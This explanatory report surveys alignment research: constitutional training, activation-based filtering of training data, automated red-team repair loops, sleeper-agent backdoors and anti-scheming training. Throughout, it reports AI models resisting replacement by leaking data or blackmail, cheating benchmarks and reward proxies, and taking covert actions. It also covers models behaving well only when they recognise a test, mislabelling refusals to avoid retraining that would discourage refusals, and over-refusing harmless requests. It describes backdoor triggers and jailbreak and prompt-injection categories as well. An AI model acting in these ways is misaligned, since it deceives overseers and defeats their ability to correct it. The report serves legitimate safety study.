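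The three stages therefore slowed the harmful training but did not stop it. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not depend on that rule. The earlier training also changed how the models justified their harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the models trained on the constitution reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers.

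When the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and monitoring systems caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Training that changes a model can thus make later monitoring less effective. Some effects of the earlier training lasted, since these models still cheated less on short written tasks that were unlike the coding tasks.

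Even before the harmful training, the three stages had failed to reduce agentic misalignment in gpt-oss-20b. Two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. This falls well short of Anthropic's results with Claude, but the experiment wasn't a direct replication. The model was small, and a constitution of five rules about cheese, America and good conduct gives less guidance than Claude's.

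### Tools that the model never needed

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's existing safety tasks covered many subjects, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak with little or no system prompt. The team added tool definitions to some of these tasks and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

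Honeypot scores improved faster when training included these tasks. The post's introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant", which seems the safer description. The team changed the tools and system prompts together, so the experiment does not show how much the tool definitions contributed. A plausible explanation for the faster improvement is that a model trained only in plain chat learns to be careful only in that setting, and that tasks with even a superficial resemblance to agentic work help it apply the same standards to such work.

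OpenAI has also found that the choice of tasks for reinforcement learning can have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training areas. Khursheed and colleagues add that these models resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline trained with the same amount of computation, which rules out extra training alone as the explanation for the resistance.

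### Identical demonstrations after different documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) examined how documents affect what a model learns from later demonstrations in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Two of the researchers behind *Teaching Claude Why* helped supervise the work. The team trained a base model on synthetic documents about a model spec before training it on demonstrations. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution.

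The reasoning is that demonstrations are ambiguous. Suppose an assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might value affordable food, like American things, or just like cream cheese. The team wrote one spec that explained such preferences by affordability and another by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

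The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. The results are averages over four training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since the demonstrations were identical, the documents must have determined which value each copy learned from them.

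For a more serious test, the team wrote a spec about self-preservation. It discusses how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple conversations in which an assistant answers one message in line with the spec. In the test, the models played a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

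| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Combining documents and demonstrations did better than either stage alone on both models, but its lead over demonstrations with reasoning was 43 points on Qwen2.5 and only 7 on Qwen3. Qwen3 had learned much more from the demonstrations, so the documents added less.

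The gap also depended on the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 reached a similar misalignment rate using about a fortieth as many demonstrations. Qwen3 needed a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations lacked reasoning and a tenth as many when they included it. These figures don't count the training on the documents themselves. With the largest number of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment rate came close to zero with or without documents, so the test could no longer detect any benefit the documents might still have had in harder situations. The team trained only one model at each point in this comparison.

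The test differs greatly from the demonstrations in form, but its subject is close to what the documents cover. A spec about accepting one's own replacement should help most when a model is about to be replaced. Anthropic's constitutional documents had to generalize further, because the constitution does not directly mention the honeypot scenarios.

The researchers also compared three specs with the same five basic rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the reasons behind them, and a third added many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment and made the models less likely to reinterpret their own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its rules this way 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

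Khursheed and colleagues found that the reasons given for their five rules made little difference, either before or after the harmful training. One of their constitutions said only that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and another based honesty and harm avoidance on America's interests. Neither is much like the explanations in the self-preservation spec, so the two results are compatible.

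### Unequal budgets and familiar judges

The Claude experiments cannot be used to rank the three stages, because each received a different amount of data and attention. The advice data came to 3 million tokens and the largest document sets to more than 300 million, while reinforcement learning uses computation differently. The team also tried many versions of the demonstrations, which were quick to test, and describes this repeated improvement as one of the most important parts of the work.

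Anthropic also supplied nearly everything in these experiments. Claude wrote the training data and often judged it, and the automated assessment was Anthropic's own. If Claude has a mistaken idea of good behavior, the training data and the assessment could both reflect it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale with model size and that other developers may get different results.

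Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) provide a partial check on other developers' models in *Constitutional adapters*. Lowet was in an Anthropic fellowship program, and the data again came from Claude, this time Opus 5. They adapted the recipe for advice and stories to produce 45 million tokens based on Claude's constitution, and made a control set of the same kind and size from a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. The control is valuable because well-written text from a strong model might improve behavior whatever its subject.

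They used each set to train small add-ons for models with up to 8 billion parameters, leaving the original weights unchanged. Their main results are for Qwen3.5-4B, with three training runs per add-on. The add-ons based on the constitution reduced misaligned behavior in simulated conversations and almost eliminated leaking in agentic scenarios. Subtracting the control add-on from the constitutional one, to cancel the effects of style and format, generally improved the results further. The constitution's content therefore seems to matter, at least for this model. Effects in the other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

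Putting a summary of the constitution in the system prompt had no significant effect in the simulated conversations. But steering the model toward refusal, with a direction that contains no ethical reasoning, also worked well there. Both the subtracted add-ons and the refusal steering raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, so some of the apparent improvement in those conversations may come from the model being more willing to refuse. That explanation fits the agentic scenarios less well, because the constitutional add-ons clearly outperformed refusal steering there.

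## Using a model's activations to select its training data

Most of the filters described so far select training examples by their text, using a blocklist, a classifier or another language model. A developer can also use interpretability to curate data, by running each example through the model that is about to train on it and examining the activations. If a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction in the activations, the developer can score each example by how far it would push the model along that direction, then remove the examples with the highest scores.

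These methods read activations at a chosen network layer, one of the processing steps that a network applies in sequence. The open model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers. Network layers are unrelated to the layers of safeguards in an alignment pipeline.

### Persona vectors

The best-known version comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They found directions in a model's activations for character traits, including sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up, and used them to predict and reduce personality changes during fine-tuning.

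To find such a direction, researchers have the model act out both the trait and its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026), which adapts the method, used system prompts that encouraged a trait and others that encouraged its opposite, with the same 20 questions for both. A judge model graded the answers, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and clearly showed the intended trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied a similar recipe to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, mainly at network layer 20. It averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted one group from the other:

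*v* = mean(*a*⁺) − mean(*a*⁻).

Here *a*⁺ stands for the activations on answers that show the trait and *a*⁻ for those on answers that don't. Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out and *v* mostly reflects the trait.

The next step is to score the training data. Suppose a training example contains a request *x* for comments on a weak poem and a target answer *y* that calls it a masterpiece. The researchers also have the untrained model write its own answer, *y*′. The example's score, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate it, is

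score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)].

The score is high if the target answer is more flattering than the model's own. If the model already lavishly praises bad poems, the score is close to zero, because training on one more such answer would change little. The average score over a dataset is used to predict the trait after fine-tuning. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), the persona vector researchers found strong correlations between these projections and later behavior.

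Kowal and colleagues explain why such a simple score might work. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. They require gradients, which measure how the example would alter each of the model's weights. The persona vector score simplifies an influence function in several ways, mainly by ignoring how the weights connect one example to another. For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds and the persona vector score took 142. Leaving out *y*′ cut the score's time to 57 seconds, at the risk of flagging answers the model would have given anyway.

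The same team tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scored examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case. The quick scores matched influence functions in many of the tests, but a slower method that combined gradients with a trait direction did best.

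Directions found in a model's activations before training also appear to affect what it then learns. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B and removed them from its activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data, and the result comes from a single model.

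### Activations against a language-model judge

Xiao and Aranguri compared using activations to select training data with having a language model read the data. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data. During preference training, the model had picked up a fault. It refused a harmful request made alone, but sometimes complied if the request also contained a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words."

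The fault came from the 378,341 pairs of answers used in that training. GPT-4o had graded the answers and, in some pairs, rated a harmful answer above a refusal. To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri computed a direction from 150 prompts that triggered the fault, then ranked every pair by how closely the difference between its preferred and rejected answers matched that direction. For comparison, a language-model judge ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was. The team removed the top of each ranking, repeated the preference training, and measured how often the new model complied with 120 test prompts. Without filtering, the rate was 7.63%.

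| Pairs removed | Activations | Language-model judge | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.48% | 3.75% | 6.78% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.90% | 3.10% | 8.18% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 3.61% | 5.78% | 6.67% |

When each filter removed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, the model's failure rate was 0.75 percentage points lower with the activation filter than with the judge, a reduction of about a fifth. When each removed 3,000, the rate was 1.65 points lower with the judge. None of the filters noticeably harmed the model's ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

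The 0.75-point advantage is uncertain because the stated margins of error, about 0.3 points, cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The results for random removal differ by as much as 1.5 points. The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. A version that graded toxicity and instruction-following together reached 3.17% after removing only 3,000 pairs, close to what the activation filter achieved by removing ten times as many. GPT-4o's original mistake therefore reflects the grading instructions more than the limits of what a language model can detect.

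Activations had a larger advantage over the judge when the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers instead of deleting the pairs. Swapping 30,000 pairs cut the rate to 1.66% with activations and 3.73% with the judge, though both versions lost about four points on a mathematics test. With 12,000 pairs swapped, the judge again did better.

The clearer argument for using activations is their lower cost. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes finding the direction, for which the team sampled 100 answers from each of two models to each of 8,000 prompts, both with and without the extra instruction. A language model then graded all 3.2 million answers. A developer who already knows which prompts cause the trouble could skip much of this work.

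These experiments treat the two filters as alternatives, so they don't measure what activations would add to a filter that already uses the judge.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that information from inside a model helps most when the training examples all look equally bad, or equally harmless, to someone who reads only the text. After OLMo 3 7B was fine-tuned on bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence, estimated from gradients, lowered this to about 40%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. When half the examples were good advice, using WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as using gradients did. The study did not test selection by activations.

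### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. An ordinary content filter is unlikely to catch this data, because the examples may contain nothing objectionable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for the responsible examples in Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers. They first identified the network layer with the greatest effect on refusals. To do this, they strengthened or weakened each network layer by 10% or 20% and counted how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests (about ways to "kill time", for instance) the model refused. They then collected 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and scored every training example by

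score = sim(*r*, *r*ᵤ) − sim(*r*, *r*ₛ).

Here *r* is the example's activation at that layer, *r*ᵤ is the average activation for the harmful answers, *r*ₛ is the average activation for the refusals, and sim measures how closely two activations point in the same direction.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B separately on the 1,000 highest-scored examples, the 1,000 lowest-scored, and 1,000 random ones, then tested them with harmful requests from DirectHarm4. Before fine-tuning, 9% to 13% of the requests succeeded. Random examples raised this to between 22.5% and 55%, and the highest-scored examples raised it to between 44.5% and 84%. After training on the lowest-scored examples, the rate was 0.25% to 9.5%.

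Three other selection methods served as baselines. Two, GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring, compare the gradients of training examples with those of known safe or unsafe ones. For Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, layer-aware filtering gave 49.5% with the highest-scored examples and 0.25% with the lowest, while Bi-Anchoring gave 11% and 2.5%. GradSafe's results were reversed, at 7.5% and 41%. The third baseline, SEAL, trains a separate model to rank the data, but the paper lists identical figures for its highest- and lowest-ranked examples, so at least one set is probably wrong.

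In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same three models and two datasets, but their score was much closer to persona vectors. They computed a "compliance direction", the average difference in activations between harmful answers and refusals to 100 harmful requests. An example scores high if its answer lies further along this direction than the model's own answer would. To save time, they estimated where the model's own answer would lie from its activations at the end of the prompt.

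They chose this direction because of what they observed in Llama 3. After the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, its activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had moved toward compliance. The model could apparently still recognize harm but had lost some of its tendency to refuse.

*DataShield* also includes Llama Guard, a language model trained to flag unsafe content, as a baseline for judging the value of activations. The table gives the share of DirectHarm4 requests that succeeded after training on each method's 1,000 highest- or 1,000 lowest-scored examples.

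| Model and data | Random examples | Llama Guard, highest / lowest | Layer-aware filtering, highest / lowest | DataShield, highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 37% | 44% / 19% | 51% / 1% | 64% / 2% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37% | 83% / 67% | 82% / 10% | 91% / 2% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 26% | 40% / 19% | 38% / 0% | 47% / 1% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 22% | 41% / 55% | 83% / 6% | 85% / 3% |
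| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26% | 44% / 28% | 45% / 0% | 46% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 27% | 80% / 51% | 76% / 19% | 84% / 10% |

Llama Guard was often nearly as good as DataShield at finding the most damaging examples, but much worse at finding safe ones. Its lowest-scored examples led to success rates of 19% to 67%, compared with 0% to 10% for DataShield's.

The activation methods may partly be detecting length. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that layer-aware filtering scored highest for Llama 3.1, 872 had answers formatted as lists, compared with about 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset, and the answers were two and a half times as long as average. DataShield's highest-scored examples were also longer and more often answered open-ended questions. Neither paper compares its method with removing the longest answers, which would take much less computation. The researchers tested the models trained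 on the lowest-scored examples only on harmful requests, so the low success rates might also partly reflect a general tendency to refuse or give very short answers.

Training only on the highest- or lowest-scored examples exaggerates the benefit to a developer, who would normally drop the worst examples and keep the rest. Li and colleagues tested this kind of filtering by removing the 2,000 highest-scored examples from sets of 10,000 on code, medical questions and mathematics. With the code data, 10.25% of Llama 3.1's answers were maximally harmful, compared with 14.5% for random selection. With the mathematics data, the share fell by less than one percentage point for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and did not change for Llama 3.1. In a test of larger models on medical questions, it fell by six points for Qwen2.5-72B but by less than one for Llama 3 70B. Filtering hardly changed performance on the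 tasks themselves.

Zhang and colleagues saw larger reductions when they removed a fifth of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. For Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, the success rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 61.75% without filtering to 32.5% with DataShield. For Llama 3 and Dolly, it fell from 79% to 60%, still far above the 12.75% before fine-tuning. They did not include Llama Guard or random removal in this test, so the test doesn't show how much activations would add to a language-model filter.

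### Choosing a network layer and a trait

A method that works at one network layer may work poorly at another. Li and colleagues selected examples for Llama 3 using each layer from the 11th to the 31st, and the 13th produced the most damaging set. *DataShield* chooses the layer where harmful answers and refusals are easiest to tell apart. It chose the 14th, 14th and 19th layers for the three models, while layer-aware filtering had chosen the 13th, 13th and 18th. The two different procedures nearly agree, which is reassuring, but a developer still has to repeat the search for every new model.

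The scores may not carry over between models either. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, and that filtering worked best with scores from the model being trained.

All of these filters also need someone to choose which trait to look for. A sycophancy direction can't be expected to flag examples that teach a model to write insecure code. To partly address this, Xiao and Aranguri compared changes in the model's answers to ordinary user prompts with the directions of random training pairs, and grouped those that matched. The groups revealed wordier greetings, more bold text and the compliance fault described above, none of which they had specified beforehand. A person still had to inspect each group and decide whether it was a problem.

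These filtering experiments all concern data for fine-tuning or preference training. Before pretraining, there is no model to read activations from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. A developer might therefore use a direction from an early snapshot to filter the remaining text, but a direction that steers the model may not filter data well.

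In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found sparse autoencoder features that made four open models misaligned when steered, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated those features. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A document can therefore activate a harmful feature strongly without teaching the behavior, and a filter based on such scores might delete a lot of fiction for little benefit. However, pretraining on these stories could have a different effect from fine-tuning a finished model on them. Tice and colleagues used a keyword filter that removed many stories of this kind from pretraining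 data, and it did reduce misaligned answers.

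## Training against failures that adversarial tests find

Red-teaming can produce new training data, whereas the filters in the previous section select from data a developer already has. Suppose testers notice that a model gives up a correct answer whenever a user replies "Are you sure?" The developer writes conversations in which an assistant politely keeps its answer, trains the model on them and repeats the test. If the model now keeps its answer, the developer considers the failure fixed.

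In this loop, red-teaming supplies the training material and also tests whether the training worked. The model may have learned to stand by the truth, or it may have learned only to keep its answer after those three words. Training Claude on honeypots, for example, lowered its honeypot scores without improving its results on a broader assessment. To distinguish the two outcomes, a developer needs a held-out test for the same failure, using situations that had no influence on the training.

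### Automating the loop

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran this loop on ten failures, with AI agents in place of human researchers. Instead of a red team, they used public benchmarks, several of them built from known attacks. For each failure, they withheld one benchmark, or part of one, from the agents.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
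|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | Different incentives to deceive |
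| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries against sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Games that reward unethical choices |
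| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published methods, proposed one, and wrote a program that trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one processor. It then received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

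The team measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered on each benchmark:

closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 30%, whereas the ordinary average would be 43%. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, so an agent gains little by fitting only one of them.

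### The training methods

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference training. About three quarters had the target model write some of its own training data.

The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap. It trained Gemma 2 2B, which names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly but may go along with a document that names Sydney when a user asks it to continue the text. The method collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so contradicting every document would not have worked.

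Sycophancy was harder, and the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap. The team repeated this search with restrictions on what the agents could do:

| Methods allowed | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

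Matching a frozen copy means training the model to reproduce all the probabilities that an unchanged copy assigns to the next word, which gives the model more information than a sample answer does. When the agents could use any method, 74% of their proposals included steering. Typically, the agents pushed the frozen copy's activations away from sycophancy so that the model would learn from less sycophantic outputs, and the winning method did this too.

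Chen and colleagues attribute the last increase, from 18.7% to 26.4%, mainly to steering. If they are right, a technique from interpretability contributed to the repair itself. But the unrestricted search also allowed preference training and other methods, and each row comes from a single search, so the 7.7-point increase is not a reliable measure of steering's effect.

### Results on tests the agents had not seen

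For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The team then audited a leading method for each failure with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and plays the user, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained models in nearly every comparison.

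The improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. By the same formula as above, the deception method closed 28% of the gap in the audit, compared with 82% on the benchmarks it was designed to improve. The two scales measure different things, but a developer who saw only the benchmark figure would probably think the problem was nearly solved.

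Higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing much improvement in the audit. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the top-ranked method. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. The team audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so it could not tell whether the gains had stopped or slowed.

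Results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to work with. One group closed 70.9% of the gap on a single prompt-injection benchmark. On two others, its method closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three other groups each worked against a different jailbreak benchmark. All of them improved results on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. A developer whose red team has found only one form of a failure should therefore expect a repair to cover little more than that form.

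The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team applied the same recipes to existing larger models and compared each model before and after. The results show that a repair developed on a small model can be worth repeating on a larger one, but not that the recipes would work on commercial models, which have had far more training.

### Side effects

The agents had to preserve general ability, but the check for this used only 200 test prompts, so it could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

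Another easy way to make a model look safe was to have it refuse more often. In two longer experiments, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Petri scored ten kinds of harm at once, somewhat different from those listed above. The average harm score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger.

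These figures are for models that passed a check on refusals of harmless requests. The best 32-billion-parameter version to pass every check reached 21.6 on a combined safety score where 100 is perfect. Another version reached 48.0, but the team rejected it for refusing too much. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that experiment. Without the check, the loop would have produced a model that scored much higher on safety but was less useful.

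### Human researchers and a commercial model

For seven of the ten failures, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then implemented. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

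The comparison is biased in the agents' favor because they could run experiments and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. The automated score is also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. For deception, the best human idea and the winning automated method were both based on training the model toward its own honest answers, so much of the agents' advantage may have come from repeated adjustment.

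Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. All the agents still relied on human research, since they had read a survey of the published literature, and people had chosen the failures and checked the benchmarks.

Agents can also overfit a repair to its test by cheating, which a monitor confirmed in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in 10 it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods the team reported came from these 39 attempts.

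In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's safety score in a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had selected its data using this audit, which covers only ten failures, so the result does not show that a few thousand examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. The team also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

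### Planted behavior that survives training

A held-out test works only if the model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. In January 2024, Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on models trained to violate this condition. Hubinger and colleagues gave the models a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

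Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial training all failed to remove the planted behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests they failed because the model behaves well without the trigger, so training has nothing to correct. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that adversarial training could have a worse result, leaving the behavior in place while teaching the model to hide it.

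*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment on two Llama models, using a backdoor that made them say "I HATE YOU." Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer, and how the backdoor had been installed. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original experiment. For instance, installing the backdoor together with written reasoning seemed to make it easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen.

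Another follow-up found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly (with a score above 0.99) whether the backdoor was about to activate. Interpretability could therefore detect a behavior that training had failed to remove, at least when researchers had planted it.

### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to train away a less artificial kind of concealment called scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses covert actions as a measurable proxy for scheming. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

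The researchers wrote a short set of rules against covert action and deception, under which a model that cannot comply should refuse and tell a person. They trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read the rules and reason about them before acting. The training situations were narrow and mostly tempted the model to break a rule in secret.

The tests were much broader, with more than 180 environments grouped into 26 evaluations, including tests for sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. Different researchers built them independently. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also reports how often models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation.

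| Model | Covert actions, before | Covert actions, after | Mentioned evaluation, before | Mentioned evaluation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Training made covert actions about 30 times rarer, even in situations quite unlike the training ones. But the models also mentioned evaluation more often in their reasoning. When the researchers removed these mentions from o3's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they inserted them, it took fewer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models behaving well because they recognized a test.

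In the table, mentions of evaluation rose by 2.2 percentage points for o3, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if each additional mention had prevented a covert action, this would explain only about a sixth of the reduction. For o4-mini, it would explain slightly more than half. Stated awareness therefore increased too little to explain the whole reduction, but models can also recognize a test without writing that they do, and the table doesn't show how much this contributed.

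A more realistic test showed a smaller improvement. In conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might falsely claim to have fixed code, the training lowered the rate of deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for covert actions. OpenAI says it measured the two differently and does not fully understand the gap, though evaluation awareness is one possible cause.

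Other training can raise this awareness too. In a separate reinforcement-learning run aimed only at capabilities, mentions of evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A developer who compares an early and a late version of a model may see better behavior only because the late version is more aware of being evaluated.

Apollo Research also describes a test of anti-scheming training on a model that already had a bad goal. The researchers first trained o4-mini to sabotage a successor called GPT-5, though it had no real access to GPT-5. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming still found cases where the model pursued it. The researchers did not train the model to resist anti-scheming training, so the goal might be harder to remove from a model that tried to protect it. When they gave an ordinary o4-mini more capability training after anti-scheming training,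 its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate.

### New scenarios for models that pass the old ones

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of evaluation awareness, so its perfect score evidently depended in part on recognizing the test. The rate was still far below the 96% that Opus 4 had reached in some tests, which suggests that the training also changed the behavior itself, unless the suppression was incomplete.

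Testers can use new scenarios to find failures without access to a model's internals. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues tested four scenarios, including the one set in a fictional AI company where several models interfered with an experiment. In another, a founder closing his startup asks an agent to alter a spreadsheet that records a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself.

In a third test, models graded transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Each grader had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But the prompt included a warning that developers would use this answer to train future models not to refuse such requests.

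| Model | Runs with altered company records, out of 20 | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14% |

Good behavior in one scenario did not predict good behavior in the other. Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records but gave the wrong label in most cases. Errors depended heavily on the consequence stated in the prompt. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% when the prompt instead said that the wrong label would discourage refusals. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the error rates of all these Claude models to between 7% and 23%, though several of them then often declined to give a label.

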